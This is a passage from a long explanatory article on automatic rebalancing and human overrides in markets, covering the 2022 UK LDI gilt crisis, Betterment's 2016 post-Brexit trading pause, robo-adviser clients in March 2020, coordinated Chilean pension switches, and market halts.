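A committee can override the rule by changing the target while keeping the schedule. After share prices fall 10%, a 60/40 fund has 57.4% in shares and would normally buy more. If the committee lowers the target to 57%, the fund instead sells shares worth 0.4% of its original assets. Parker and Sun point out that pension funds and endowments often adjust their targets in response to the market, and suspect that these investors rebalance more slowly and less fully than target-date funds. Harvey and colleagues show that US public pension funds' average holdings stayed close to their stated targets from 2003 to 2022, but this could also happen if the targets followed the market. The average target stayed near 60/40 throughout, so the committees can't have moved it far in the same direction for long. Yearly averages would not show whether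 a committee held off buying for a few weeks in March 2020.

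## Pension funds and the gilt market in autumn 2022

Target-date funds could keep buying shares in March 2020 partly because they hadn't borrowed. British pension schemes had put a lot of money into funds that had borrowed, and in September 2022 those funds began selling UK government bonds (gilts) faster than other investors would buy them. Together, the schemes had far more than enough money elsewhere to prevent the sales, but much of it reached the funds late or not at all.

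### Why pension schemes borrowed to buy gilts

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement, often one that rises with inflation. The scheme needs less money today when interest rates are higher, because its savings will grow faster. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, give the example of a scheme that must pay £100, adjusted for inflation, in 40 years. With inflation at 2% and the interest rate at 3%, the scheme needs £67.70 now, which is 100 × (1.02/1.03)⁴⁰. If expected inflation rises to 2.5%, it needs £82.30. By the same formula, it needs about £46 if inflation stays at 2% and the interest rate rises to 4%.

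The scheme can remove this risk by spending £67.70 on a 40-year index-linked gilt, whose payments rise with inflation, because the gilt's price moves in step with the value of the promise. Many schemes couldn't afford to do this for all their promises. More than 40% were in deficit in August 2021, and more than 20% still were a year later. They also wanted shares and other assets that might earn more and close the gap.

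Liability-driven investment (LDI) lets a pension scheme hedge its liabilities and still seek higher returns, usually by borrowing. Hall (2023), in *With Leverage Comes Responsibility*, describes a small scheme with £150 of assets and pension promises that rise and fall in value like £200 of long-dated gilts. The scheme puts £100 into an LDI fund, which borrows another £100 and buys £200 of gilts, so the fund's leverage is 2. The scheme invests its remaining £50 in assets with higher expected returns.

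Funds borrowed mostly through repo, the short-term secured loans that hedge funds also used in the Treasury market. They added to their exposure with interest rate swaps, on which they received a fixed rate and paid a floating one, so they lost money when rates rose.

Higher yields don't make such a scheme poorer. If gilt prices fall 25%, the scheme in Hall's example loses £50 on its gilts, but the value of its pension promises also falls by £50. A scheme that has hedged only part of its promises ends up better off. However, the saving on pensions is spread over decades and produces no cash, while the fund's lenders want more collateral immediately.

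### Three choices after a loss

Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argues that a leveraged investor has only three choices after a loss. In his example, a fund starts with £200 of gilts and £100 of debt. A 25% fall in the value of the gilts reduces them to £150, which halves the fund's capital to £50 and raises its leverage from 2 to 3.

The fund can bring its leverage back to 2 by selling £50 of gilts and repaying £50 of debt, as the general leverage formula requires. The sale adds to the fall in prices and leaves the scheme with £100 of gilts against promises worth £150, so the scheme has lost a third of its hedge.

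Alternatively, the fund can accept the higher leverage and sell nothing. Its lender may not object, since £150 of gilts still covers a £100 loan. But if prices drop by another third, the gilts will be worth no more than the debt. Before that happens, the manager or the lender will sell the entire position. Hall calls this "cliff-edge" deleveraging. Such a sale may have seemed unlikely when schemes first invested, because gilts would have to lose half their starting value, but in autumn 2022 long-dated gilts traded at less than half their January price.

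The remaining choice is to raise capital. If the scheme pays in £25 and the fund uses it to repay debt, the fund has £150 of gilts on £75 of capital, and its leverage returns to 2 without a sale. The payment is half the size of the sale it replaces. In general, let V be the value of the gilts, E the fund's capital before any payment, and L its leverage target. A sale of s restores the target if (V − s)/E = L, and a payment of c restores it if V/(E + c) = L, so s = Lc. With a leverage target of 4, each pound of new capital replaces four pounds of sales.

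Hall prefers this choice for both the scheme and the market, provided schemes keep enough cash and can move it quickly. The scheme in his example has £50 outside the fund, so it can afford the £25. The payment puts more of its money at risk in gilts, but any further loss on the hedge comes with a matching fall in the cost of its pensions.

According to Hall, small forced sales do little damage because other investors buy when the price drops below what they consider fair. A shock such as a change in government policy can lower the fair price itself. Ordinary buyers then wait until the market price falls below the new fair price, and dealers trade less because they are unsure what that price is. Meanwhile, the leveraged funds have to respond to the whole fall, including the part that the news justified.

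### 22 September to 14 October

LDI funds began September 2022 with about £300 billion of assets, 88% of them in gilts, and had borrowed about half the money. Yields were already rising, and by 22 September the funds' average leverage had risen from 1.9 to just under 2.4, partly because they had borrowed another £17 billion through repo and bought £5.7 billion of gilts. A fund sticking to a fixed leverage target would have been selling during those weeks.

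On 22 September, the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 2.25% and confirmed that it would start selling gilts it had bought in earlier years to support the economy. The next day the government announced its "mini-budget", which investors expected to require more borrowing. The 30-year gilt yield rose by 130 basis points in three trading days. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), the Bank's own account of the episode, says this was three times the largest earlier move over a similar period.

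*Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis*, by Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues, reports from transaction records that LDI and pension funds faced collateral calls of about £66 billion in those few days, some 80% of them on repo. The funds' net gilt sales were only about £6 billion, so they must have met most of the calls with cash and other collateral they already had. Even so, the market could hardly absorb the sales. Some funds were close to running out of capital, and if they had, their lenders would have seized the gilts and sold them.

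At 11 a.m. on 28 September, the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion a day of gilts with at least 20 years left to run. It planned to stop on 14 October, after buying at most £65 billion. Yields fell sharply that day and then rose again as funds kept selling.

By then the strain was worst in index-linked gilts, which make up about a quarter of the market. LDI funds owned a large share of these bonds, and when they started selling there were few other buyers. For a while dealers bought index-linked gilts from the funds and sold ordinary gilts to the Bank, but by 10 October they could not hold any more. The Bank doubled its daily purchase limit that day and extended its purchases to index-linked gilts on 11 October. Bid-ask spreads on 30-year gilts had by then widened from 0.5 to 2.5 basis points, almost twice their peak in March 2020.

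The Bank stopped buying on 14 October, as it had promised. It had bought £19.3 billion of gilts, including £7.2 billion of index-linked ones.

Pinter (2023), in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, matched records of gilt trades with records of repo and swaps. LDI managers, pension schemes and insurers sold more than £36 billion of gilts, after subtracting purchases, between 23 September and 14 October. Firms with more debt secured on index-linked gilts before the crisis sold more during it: 1% more borrowing went with about 0.5% more sales. (The later study by Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker counts £25 billion of sales up to the end of October. It leaves out insurers and schemes that hold gilts in their own names, and it uses face values.)

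Three firms made more than 70% of the sector's sales to dealers, an average of almost a quarter each. This was a far larger share than a typical large hedge fund had in the Treasury sales of March 2020. If one of the three had been able to pause, the effect on the market would probably have been noticeable. But they sold most heavily in the last week of the crisis. Other firms made most of the sales of ordinary gilts in the first days, so a pause by the three in September would have helped less than their share of total sales suggests.

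### How much of the fall the sales caused

The mini-budget and the forced sales both pushed gilt prices down, so the total fall is a poor measure of either effect. To separate them, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker compared gilts of similar maturity in the same hour of the same day. News about government borrowing should affect two such gilts about equally. If LDI funds owned a lot of one and little of the other at the start of September, a price gap that opened between the two probably came from the funds' selling.

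LDI funds owned 43% of the bonds in the third of gilts they favoured most and 3% in the third they favoured least. Prices of heavily and lightly held gilts moved together until the mini-budget. By 27 September, the heavily held gilts were 6.87% cheaper than expected from the comparison with lightly held ones. This gap closed when the Bank of England intervened, widened again to 7.77% by 11 October, and disappeared by the end of the month. Bad news about those particular bonds would have caused a lasting discount, so it does not explain this one.

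The researchers conclude that LDI selling caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices just after the mini-budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it is much less certain than the 6.87% discount. The most heavily held gilts fell 23.0% within days, and the least held fell 6.3%. The discount equals 30% of the larger fall and nearly half of the average of the two.

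The true effect could be larger, because the comparison misses selling pressure that spread to all gilts. The raw difference of 16.7 percentage points would overstate it, because LDI funds favoured longer-dated gilts, which lose more when yields rise. It is plausible that LDI selling caused half of the fall in gilt prices. The other half may not all be due to the mini-budget, because the Bank had confirmed its own gilt sales the day before.

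If forced selling doubled the initial fall in gilt prices, the loop gain was about 0.5, similar to that for SK Hynix shares in 2026. The gain could well have been higher if the Bank of England had waited another day or two to intervene.

### What was automatic and what people decided

The collateral calls were close to automatic, because repo and swap contracts set out what a fund owes when prices change. If a fund didn't pay, its lender could sell the gilts. LDI funds' prospectuses also usually required capital of at least 5% to 10% of assets, and many defined "deleveraging events" that obliged the manager to act. The manager then had some discretion over whether to sell gilts or ask investors for more money.

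Before the fund received that money, a scheme's trustees usually had to approve the payment, someone had to sell other assets to raise the cash, and the LDI manager had to process it. If any of them was too slow, the fund sold gilts. The trustees usually had to consent to the payment that would have prevented the sale, but not to the sale itself. They therefore could not block the sale by doing nothing, as a client can in a system that requires consent for each trade.

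Some potential buyers also used their discretion to wait. Hedge funds started September with about £200 billion of bets against gilts and made large profits as prices fell, so most of them probably had money to spend. They bought £8.6 billion of gilts in the two weeks after the mini-budget, but 44% of that came in the few hours before the Bank's announcement on 28 September. Five funds made two thirds of that morning's purchases. A fund that bought long-dated gilts that morning and sold them at the end of the day would have earned about 40% without borrowing.

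The hedge funds did most of their buying after several days of forced sales. Pinter and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to time the bottom of the market, perhaps by guessing when the Bank of England would act, but they stress that the evidence is only suggestive. The funds may instead have feared further losses.

### Schemes with money and funds without it

At the end of August 2022, UK corporate pension schemes and their LDI funds together held assets of about £1,581 billion. These included £661 billion of government bonds, £377 billion of corporate bonds and £191 billion of listed shares. Even at the height of the crisis, the LDI funds' debts came to no more than 15% to 20% of the combined balance sheet. With an average leverage of about 2, roughly £13 billion of new capital, less than 1% of the combined assets, would have replaced the funds' £25 billion of gilt sales.

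*What caused the LDI crisis?*, a post by Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker on the Bank of England's staff blog, uses an example to show how an LDI fund can fail even when the pension scheme that owns it has ample assets. A scheme has £100 and wants £150 of gilts. It could borrow £50 and buy them directly. Or it could keep £70 in cash and put £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows another £120 to buy the gilts.

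Under both arrangements, the scheme has £150 of gilts and £50 of debt net of cash. If gilt prices fall 20%, the gilts are worth £120 either way. The scheme that borrowed directly still has more than twice as much in gilts as it owes. The LDI fund owes £120, the full value of its gilts, and is in technical default even though the scheme that owns it has £70 in the bank. The fund has to sell gilts unless the trustees move some of that cash into it in time.

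A reader of the post doubted that UK rules would let a scheme borrow directly on this scale, since schemes may borrow only to meet temporary cash needs. If the reader is right, the first arrangement is more useful as a comparison than as a reform. Life insurers, which come close to it in practice, had similar assets and debts to the pension schemes but held the debt on their own balance sheets, and they came under much less stress.

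The separation was greatest in pooled LDI funds, which each typically invest for more than 20 small schemes. Large schemes more often had their own mandate or fund. The table combines Hall's description of the two types with the number of investors.

| | Single-client mandates and funds | Pooled funds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of liabilities hedged through LDI | about 85% | about 15% |
| Usual leverage | 2 to 3 | 2 to 5, sometimes higher |
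| Lender's claim on a scheme's other assets | some | less |
| Rebalancing | more flexible, adapted to the client | stricter |
| Schemes that must supply new capital | one | typically more than 20 |

Higher leverage gave the pooled funds less time. A 20% fall in gilt prices raises a fund's leverage to about 2.7 if it started at 2, and to 16 if it started at 4. Each scheme in a pool also had a reason to hold back money. In a pool of 20 equal schemes, one that pays in £1 million alone bears the whole cost but gets only a twentieth of the protection, so it does better if the other 19 pay.

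In the weeks after the mini-budget, pooled funds sold about 13 percentage points more of their gilts than single-client funds did, after allowing for differences in their balance sheets, liquidity risk and managers. The blog post's figure is 11 points, apparently from an earlier estimate. Pooled funds had 19% of the LDI assets in the study. If they held gilts in the same proportion as the other funds, the extra 13 points come to about £6.5 billion, or a quarter of what all the LDI funds sold. Single-client funds also had to wait for trustees, so this may understate the total effect of slow transfers.

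The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from delay and how much from reluctance. Nobody has published how many trustee meetings were held or how many hours approvals took. A scheme might have refused to pay because it hoped others would, or because limited liability let it walk away from a losing fund. Whether schemes were slow or unwilling, the fund sold because people had not provided capital, but a faster procedure would fix only the delay.

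The sales on 14 October, the last day of the Bank's purchases, are better evidence of delay. Funds sold a large amount of long-dated gilts that day, although schemes had had 13 working days to raise cash while the Bank supported the market. According to Hall, the sellers still needed their hedge and the price wasn't attractive. He blames schemes that couldn't deliver capital and LDI managers that couldn't process it. He finds it understandable that schemes didn't pay within the first few days, but not that they didn't pay within 13. Some funds may also have chosen to sell that day because the Bank would no longer be buying on Monday.

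These events are the main evidence that a human step can make a forced sale worse. The fund had to bring its leverage back within its limit. A payment from the scheme would have done this without any sale, but people had to approve the payment first. Trustees could have approved such transfers in advance, up to a fixed amount, so the cash could move without another meeting, but this would have removed a check on where members' money goes. That check is worth more to a scheme whose LDI position is too large for its pension promises than to one that is properly hedged.

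Putting more capital into the LDI funds would also have strained other markets. Pension schemes sold assets outside their LDI portfolios to raise cash, and Henning and colleagues estimate that the schemes and LDI funds together sold about £10 billion of corporate bonds. If every scheme had paid at once, more of the selling would have shifted to those other markets. Total sales could still have been smaller, because each £1 paid in replaces £2 or more of gilt sales.

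### Why the Bank could stop the spiral

If a fund manager had refused to sell gilts, the lender would soon have demanded collateral and then sold the gilts itself. LDI managers also had little capital to protect their clients' positions. The Bank of England could buy gilts by creating central bank reserves, and it could hold the gilts until other buyers returned because no lender could force it to sell.

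Officials considered lending through banks instead, which is usually a central bank's first choice because the borrower keeps the risk. But the funds were selling to reduce their debts, and another loan would have added to those debts. Only selling assets or getting new capital from the schemes could reduce the funds' leverage. The Bank therefore bought gilts, and the schemes used the time to raise cash.

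LDI and pension funds sold far more gilts during the Bank of England's purchases than before them, about £37 billion by the estimate of Henning and colleagues. With a large buyer in the market, each sale pushed prices down less. The announcement seems to have worked faster than the Federal Reserve's in March 2020, since the discount on heavily held gilts disappeared the same day. But the discount returned in October, when many funds still had to sell and the Bank was not yet buying index-linked gilts.

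The Bank bought less than a third of the £65 billion it had first offered to buy, partly because of how it set prices. In its daily auctions, it accepted only offers whose yield exceeded the market yield by more than a margin it did not disclose beforehand. If the market yield was 4% and the margin was one basis point, for example, it would reject any offer at or below 4.01%. The Bank therefore paid less than the market price, so sellers who could find another buyer had no reason to use the auctions. Several LDI funds offered gilts well below market prices in the last few days of the auctions, which suggests that they had no choice.

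This method needs a reliable market price, and by 10 October index-linked gilts no longer had one. Small trades could shift the prices on dealers' screens, and nobody could sell much at those prices. The Bank instead made each gilt's closing yield on 10 October the minimum at which it would buy, and left other buyers free to pay more.

Officials also chose the deadline deliberately, based on how long they thought schemes and funds would need if they worked fast. On 11 October the Bank's governor repeated that there would be no extension, and sales to the Bank increased. Pinter and colleagues argue that a fixed end date can help with the problem in pooled funds, because a scheme that waits for others to pay knows when the wait must end. A deadline that came too early could have restarted the spiral. Good information about who still had to sell may have helped prevent this, and Alexander and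 colleagues say that information was critical to the design.

Between 29 November and 12 January, the Bank sold all the gilts it had bought, on 12 trading days. It sold only at or above the market's mid-price. Officials could refuse to sell a gilt whose price had dropped significantly since the previous day, and they were willing to sell nothing if demand was weak. Critics of automated trading want this kind of human override, and the Bank could use it easily because it had no leverage limit to meet. An LDI manager with the same instructions would have reached the lender's limit within days.

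### Larger buffers and the gilt market since

Before the crisis, LDI funds kept enough cash to cover a large historical rise in yields over a few days. The four-day rise in September 2022 was more than twice the largest previous one since 2000. In March 2023, the Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of about 250 basis points, on top of a reserve for other risks and day-to-day moves. A rise of 250 basis points is nearly twice the rise in the 30-year yield in the three days after the mini-budget.

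Under the standard, funds can use much less leverage. A 20-year gilt loses roughly 20% of its value when its yield rises by 100 basis points, and about 40% when it rises by 250. A fund that held only such gilts at a leverage of 2.5 would lose all its capital in the larger rise. To survive it, the fund must start with lower leverage or have other money to draw on. Schemes must therefore put more of their assets into the hedge, which leaves less for shares and other investments.

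Schemes should also be able to deliver collateral to their LDI funds within five days. The rule doesn't limit how long trustees can deliberate, but schemes that need more than five days should keep a larger buffer, sized to the time they need.

Pinter and colleagues doubt that too much leverage was the main problem, because the LDI debts were small relative to the schemes' assets. They would rather link the balance sheets of the LDI funds and the schemes more closely so that cash can move quickly, and they see limits on leverage as helpful in the meantime. Hall puts more of the responsibility on trustees and their consultants. He thinks a scheme that can't meet a call for capital under stress shouldn't own a leveraged product, however small its staff.

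The standard had its first test within months, when the 30-year index-linked yield rose by 82 basis points between the end of March and late May 2023. Some funds called for new capital while their buffers were still much larger than in 2022. Hall judged that the recommendations were working broadly as intended. However, schemes had about two months to respond, so this was a mild test of their ability to pay within five days.

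Gilts came under pressure again in 2026, first after the Iran war broke out and then in May, during a political crisis over the prime minister's future. City AM's *Pension fund snaps up cut-price government bonds amid Starmer sell-off* reported that Standard Life, a large pensions and annuities company, bought more gilts during the May sell-off because it thought long-dated ones had become better value. The 30-year yield rose from about 5% at the beginning of March to about 5.9% at the start of October, according to Professional Pensions' *The Big Question* (2026). It rose by more than that in three days in 2022, which overwhelmed LDI funds.

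Pension schemes are also better funded than they were. A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026) reports the Pensions Regulator's estimate that, at the end of 2025, 90% of schemes had more assets than their funding targets required. An index from the accountancy firm PwC puts schemes' combined surplus at £205 billion and their assets at 123% of what they need, according to Professional Pensions' *DB funding levels remain 'well above' low dependency and buyout targets* (2026).

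A scheme in surplus has less reason to borrow. If the scheme in Hall's example had £200 instead of £150, it could buy all its gilts outright and would never face a collateral call. But a surplus doesn't get cash to an LDI fund any faster, and schemes in 2022 were short of time more than money. In its 2026 statement, the regulator again told trustees to have robust operational processes for market shocks.

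## When advisers and clients override a robo-adviser

In 2022, British pension schemes had to find cash within days or lose their gilts. Robo-adviser clients generally own their funds outright, so no lender can force them to sell. They and the firm can stop a trade at little immediate cost, so robo-advisers are a good place to study how people use overrides when they are free to choose.

### From questionnaire to trade

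In *Good old lockdown*, Boulu-Reshef and Jones describe how the leading robo-adviser in France sets up an account. A new client answers questions about income, wealth, goals and attitude to losses. A program turns the answers into a weighted score and recommends a risk profile from 1 to 10, though the client may choose a different one. Profile 1 holds only money market assets. Higher profiles hold more in share funds, while the percentage in bond funds rises up to profile 6 and then falls.

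The profile fixes the target weights, and the account then follows a fixed-weight rule. To avoid constant small trades, a program can use a threshold rule, as some pension funds do. Suppose the target is 60% shares and the threshold is a drift of three percentage points. If bonds hold their value, shares must fall 11.6% before their weight drops to 57%. The program then sells bonds to buy shares worth about 2.8% of the account's original value. New deposits can reduce the trading needed if the program spends them on whatever is below target.

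The adviser generally sets these parameters, and the algorithm applies them. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that they are routinely unrelated to market conditions.

Clients of the French firm can only deposit money, withdraw it, or change their risk profile. They cannot veto individual trades, but changing their profile can cause a much larger trade than the one it replaces. After a 10% fall in shares, a 60/40 account would normally buy 2.4 of shares for every 100 it held before the fall. If the client switches to a profile with 40% in shares, the account instead sells 16.4. It takes the purchases of nearly seven clients who keep the 60/40 profile to offset that sale.

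The firm can change the targets or hold back every client's orders. According to the SEC's *Robo-Advisers* (2017), such firms typically manage money at their own discretion, without needing a client's consent for each trade. Other systems only advise. *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (Brière and Bianchi, 2022) studies one for employee savings plans that proposes rebalancing and leaves the decision to the saver.

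### Betterment's pause after the Brexit vote

On Friday 24 June 2016, the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the New York robo-adviser Betterment stopped trading for all its clients. It managed $4.8 billion at the time, and Wall Street had its largest sell-off in ten months that day, according to Reuters. The pause lasted from the market's opening at 9.30 a.m. until about noon. Betterment never traded in the first half hour, so its staff extended an existing delay by a little under two hours.

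Financial Planning's *After trading halt, Betterment suffers its own Brexit shock* gives the fullest account of the decision. Betterment's team had watched US share futures and European markets overnight and expected a rough opening. In the morning they monitored bid-ask spreads in the exchange-traded funds that Betterment uses, and waited for market makers to return and short-term prices to settle. They decided to restart at around 11.45 a.m., and the system then processed all the waiting orders.

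Betterment gave two reasons for pausing trading. The first was the cost of trading. Its spokesman told ThinkAdvisor (2016) that the firm had a duty to get clients a good price and resumed once spreads were acceptable. The second was to protect long-term investors from volatility, which chief executive Jon Stein described on television as part of the firm's duty to them. Spreads can show whether the first reason was sound, but the second depends on whether a client who wants to sell in a falling market is making a mistake, and some clients may sell because they need the money.

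Financial advisers who used Betterment's platform for their own clients got a short email that morning, and a longer one after a network of planners asked for details. Betterment told its retail clients nothing. The spokesman said these clients relied on the firm for day-to-day decisions, but Stein later accepted that Betterment needed to communicate better. *What Betterment's Trading Halt After Brexit Teaches About Robo Advisors* (Hatzakis, 2016) quotes him as considering notices in the app or by email.

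Betterment's contract allowed the pause. Under its terms, access might be "limited or unavailable during periods of market volatility", and the firm could suspend it with or without notice, according to InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016). But the terms didn't specify how much volatility would justify a suspension or what would end one. CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) adds that Betterment had never suspended trading before, even on days that were about as volatile, so clients couldn't have learned the trigger from experience either.

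Wealthfront, SigFig, FutureAdvisor and Personal Capital all kept trading. Wealthfront and SigFig saw no problem with how the market was handling trades, though both had a commercial interest in saying so. Aaron Klein, who ran a risk analysis firm, thought Betterment's pause was defensible for retail clients, who had delegated their decisions to the company, but he objected to locking out professional advisers, who had hired it only to carry out their own decisions. Of 644 readers who answered a CFA Institute poll, 66% said advisers should never limit clients' trading without permission.

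### Did the pause help?

The financial planner Michael Kitces told Financial Planning that most of the sell-off happened in the first 30 minutes and that prices were flat afterwards. The usual delay would have covered that half hour. A reader named Tad Borek made a similar point in the comments on RIABiz's *Betterment shut down trading post-Brexit to dodge 'trading blindly into extraordinary volatility'*. He argued that exchange-traded funds were extremely volatile only very early in the day, and that average prices after noon were lower than those for the whole day. If so, the pause helped clients who were buying and hurt those who were selling. He gave no figures, so his claim still needs to be checked.

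To show that the pause helped, Betterment would need to compare spreads at 10 a.m. and 11.45 a.m. and count the buy and sell orders it was holding. Its statements to reporters included neither the comparison nor the count. Suppose, for example, that shares had fallen 2% and trading at 10 a.m. cost an extra 0.2%. A 60/40 account of $10,000 without a drift threshold would need to buy about $48 of shares, so waiting would save it about ten cents. A client selling the whole account would save $20 on the spread by waiting, but would lose about $60 if shares fell another 1% in the meantime.

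The pause therefore mattered mainly to clients who had placed orders themselves. Its effect on the market must have been negligible. If every dollar at Betterment had been in 60/40 portfolios, restoring the weights after a 2% fall would have required about $23 million of purchases, and a drift threshold would probably have prevented nearly all of them.

Betterment also said that its half-hour delay had helped clients avoid the flash crash of August 2015, when prices of many exchange-traded funds briefly collapsed at the opening. This is plausible, though it is the firm's own claim. Another advantage of the fixed delay was that the client agreement disclosed it. The extension depended on staff judgement, which would have been much harder to exercise in a longer fall. A securities expert quoted by Hatzakis asked whether Betterment would have stayed closed if the market had kept falling, and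 when it would have reopened.

Rick Fleming, the SEC's investor advocate, raised much the same worry at the agency's Fintech Forum that November. Financial Advisor reports that he said a severe downturn had not yet tested robo-advisers, and asked whether investors would be able to get at their money.

In February 2017, SEC staff issued guidance asking robo-advisers to disclose when they might override the algorithm. Dorsey & Whitney (2017) reproduces the staff's example of a firm that halts trading in stressed markets, which is very close to what Betterment had done. The staff also wanted firms to warn clients that the algorithm might rebalance without regard to market conditions. They proposed no new rules, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance*. A client who reads such a disclosure knows that trading may pause, but may still not know when to expect it.

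### What clients did in March 2020

US share prices fell 34% between 19 February and 23 March 2020, which gave clients a much stronger reason to panic than the Brexit vote had. *Portfolio Delegation and 401(k) Plan Participant Responses to COVID-19* (Blanchett, Finke and Reuter, 2020) provides the best evidence on how they behaved. It compares the accounts of 617,376 savers in 531 US workplace retirement plans at the end of December 2019 and the end of March 2020.

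About 54% of these savers had delegated their portfolios to a single target-date fund or a managed account, in which a robo-adviser picks a mix of investments to suit the individual. Only 2.0% of those who had delegated changed their portfolios during the quarter, compared with 16.6% of those who ran at least part of their own. Savers with managed accounts made changes even less often than those in target-date funds.

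Part of the gap surely reflects differences between savers who delegate and those who don't. Savers with everything in a target-date fund had $43,100 on average, while fully self-directed savers had $195,500 and were almost five years older. Many delegated savers had probably never chosen their fund. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for many personal characteristics and compared people within the same plan, but such controls don't capture how closely someone watches the market. One of the three researchers worked for a Morningstar business that sells managed accounts and target-date services to such plans.

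Self-directed savers had to place their own trades to restore their target weights, so some of their changes may have been purchases of shares. The 16.6% therefore does not measure panic selling. Across the whole sample, the average percentage held in shares fell by only 0.6 points, excluding the effect of price changes.

The comparison excluded 9,446 people who emptied their accounts. Many of them probably needed cash, because withdrawals rose sharply among savers who had lost their jobs. A firm that blocked sales to prevent panic would have harmed them.

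Blanchett and colleagues found no sign that savers who changed their portfolios earned less over the quarter. But their data end eight days after the market's low point, and the cost of selling in a crash comes mostly from staying out too long. Suppose a client holds 60 in shares and 40 in bonds. If shares fall 30% and the client sells the remaining 42, then buys back only after prices have fully recovered, the client ends up with 82 instead of 100. A study that stopped shortly after the sale would miss nearly all of this loss.

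The French robo-adviser's records, which Boulu-Reshef and Jones obtained, cover a longer period but offer no comparison with other investors. Clients made 141 withdrawals in March 2020, worth €2.5 million, up from 74 worth €0.9 million in February. They deposited €11.1 million in March, but some of that came from new clients, so the total overstates how calm existing clients were. Withdrawals were 23% of deposits that month, compared with 37% in December 2018, during a milder fall in share prices.

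Human advisers seem to have a similar calming effect. *RIAs Proved Their Worth During March 2020 Meltdown, Study Says* (Bartalos, 2021) reports an academic finding that clients of independent investment advisers tend to sell less and buy more when markets tumble. Clients may therefore show restraint because they have handed over the decision, whether to a person or a program. In 2016, Vanguard's advice service combined the two. Clients had to phone an adviser before trading, and the adviser tried to calm them down but made the trade if they insisted. Such a call gives frightened clients time to think and still lets those who need cash get it.

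Clients can affect the market as much by leaving a robo-adviser's rebalancing alone as by selling. US robo-advisers managed about $83 billion at the end of 2016. If all of it had been in 60/40 portfolios, robo-advisers would have bought about $2 billion of shares after a 10% fall in share prices, as long as clients didn't interfere. That is much less than target-date funds buy, but it has the same steadying effect.

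The clients in these studies dealt with questionnaires and formulas. The records end before chatbots that give investment advice became common, and before the market falls of 2022 and April 2025. A frightened client can argue with a chatbot or ask it for reasons to sell. We can't tell from the 2020 data whether this leads to more overrides or fewer, and the question remains open.

### Chilean savers who followed one adviser

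Individual clients who override a rule at different times, for their own reasons, hardly affect prices. In Chile, however, many pension savers moved their money on the same days because they were following the same advice.

Chilean workers can switch their retirement savings between funds that hold mostly shares and funds that hold mostly government bonds. An advisory firm often told savers when to switch. Da, Larrain and colleagues (2018), in *Destabilizing Financial Advice*, treated each recommendation as an event and examined the accompanying fund flows and price movements. They found large, coordinated flows between funds, significant pressure on share prices and higher stock market volatility.

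The largest spikes in transfers almost always coincided with a recommendation, and they came from many small savers rather than a few wealthy ones. *Price Pressure from Coordinated Noise Trading*, an earlier draft by Da, Larrain and colleagues (2015), describes how savers often moved their entire balance. By 2020 the pension companies managed about $200 billion, or 80% of Chile's annual output, so each 1% of savings that moved was worth $2 billion.

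The firm's recommendations mostly followed short-term market trends, so they were a looser version of the rules that sell when prices fall. A saver with 60 in shares who leaves the market after a 10% drop sells 54, which is more than the combined purchases of 22 savers who rebalance to 60/40 after the same drop. Savers who followed the advice gained little, because it did not consistently beat staying put.

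The firm issued its recommendations in response to recent prices, not at random, so the news that prompted the advice could also have caused some of the price movement around it. This makes the exact effect on prices harder to measure than the effect on flows, because savers are unlikely to have timed those flows so precisely without a common signal.

Restrictions on how the pension funds could trade made the coordination worse, because each saver gained by switching when others did. Suppose a fund can pay out only 5% of its assets a day and savers with 20% of the money ask to leave. The last of them waits until the fourth day and gets a price lowered by three days of selling. Anyone who expects others to follow the advice therefore has a reason to follow it immediately, even if the advice is worthless.

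The pension funds responded by holding more cash, which shifted part of the cost to savers who had ignored the adviser. If a fund keeps an extra 5% of its assets in cash and shares earn five percentage points a year more than cash, everyone in the fund loses a quarter of a percentage point of return a year. In a working-paper version of the study, Da, Larrain and colleagues concluded that letting savers switch without limit may impose costs on the wider market.

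Each saver had to decide to switch, and no program placed these orders. Supporters of human override want to add that step to automated systems, but here it didn't make the decisions independent, because the savers were all acting on one firm's opinion. A robo-adviser that asks a million clients to approve the same trade on the same morning could get the same result. Jim Allen of the CFA Institute raised this risk at the SEC's *Fintech Forum* (2016). He thought it was useful that two human advisers often give the same client different advice, because when it comes to systemic risk "you don't want everybody going the same way".

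Chile's Financial Stability Council commissioned outside advice on the problem. Mosher and Antolin (2020), in *Effects of fund switches for Chilean pension members and their macroeconomic/financial impact*, considered both limits on switching and the regulation of advisers. A limit slows the selling, but savers who expect it to restrict them have a reason to switch before it does. Regulating advisers avoids this problem, but the rules would have to cover anyone with a large enough following.

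## Market halts and withdrawal limits in a crisis

A halt to all trading or withdrawals, like the limits on switching in Chile, can make people rush to act before it takes effect. The table compares four crises in which exchanges or investment funds imposed such a halt, or could have.

| Date | Market | Who or what could stop it | Length of the stop | What others did beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
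| 6 May 2010 | US share futures | The exchange's computer, instantly | 5 seconds | Nothing, as it came without warning |
| 4 and 7 January 2016 | Chinese shares | Fixed price limits | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | Sold as the limits came near |
| March 2020 | US money-market funds | Fund boards, once liquid assets fell below a threshold | Up to 10 working days, never used | Withdrew from funds near the threshold |
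| 8 March 2022 | Nickel in London | The exchange's managers, after hours of rising prices | 8 days, with the day's trades cancelled | Little, as few expected it |

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

By the early afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes had lost more than 4%. They then dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, published the official account of this "flash crash", *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It gives the largest role to a single order. At 2.32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares that it owned.

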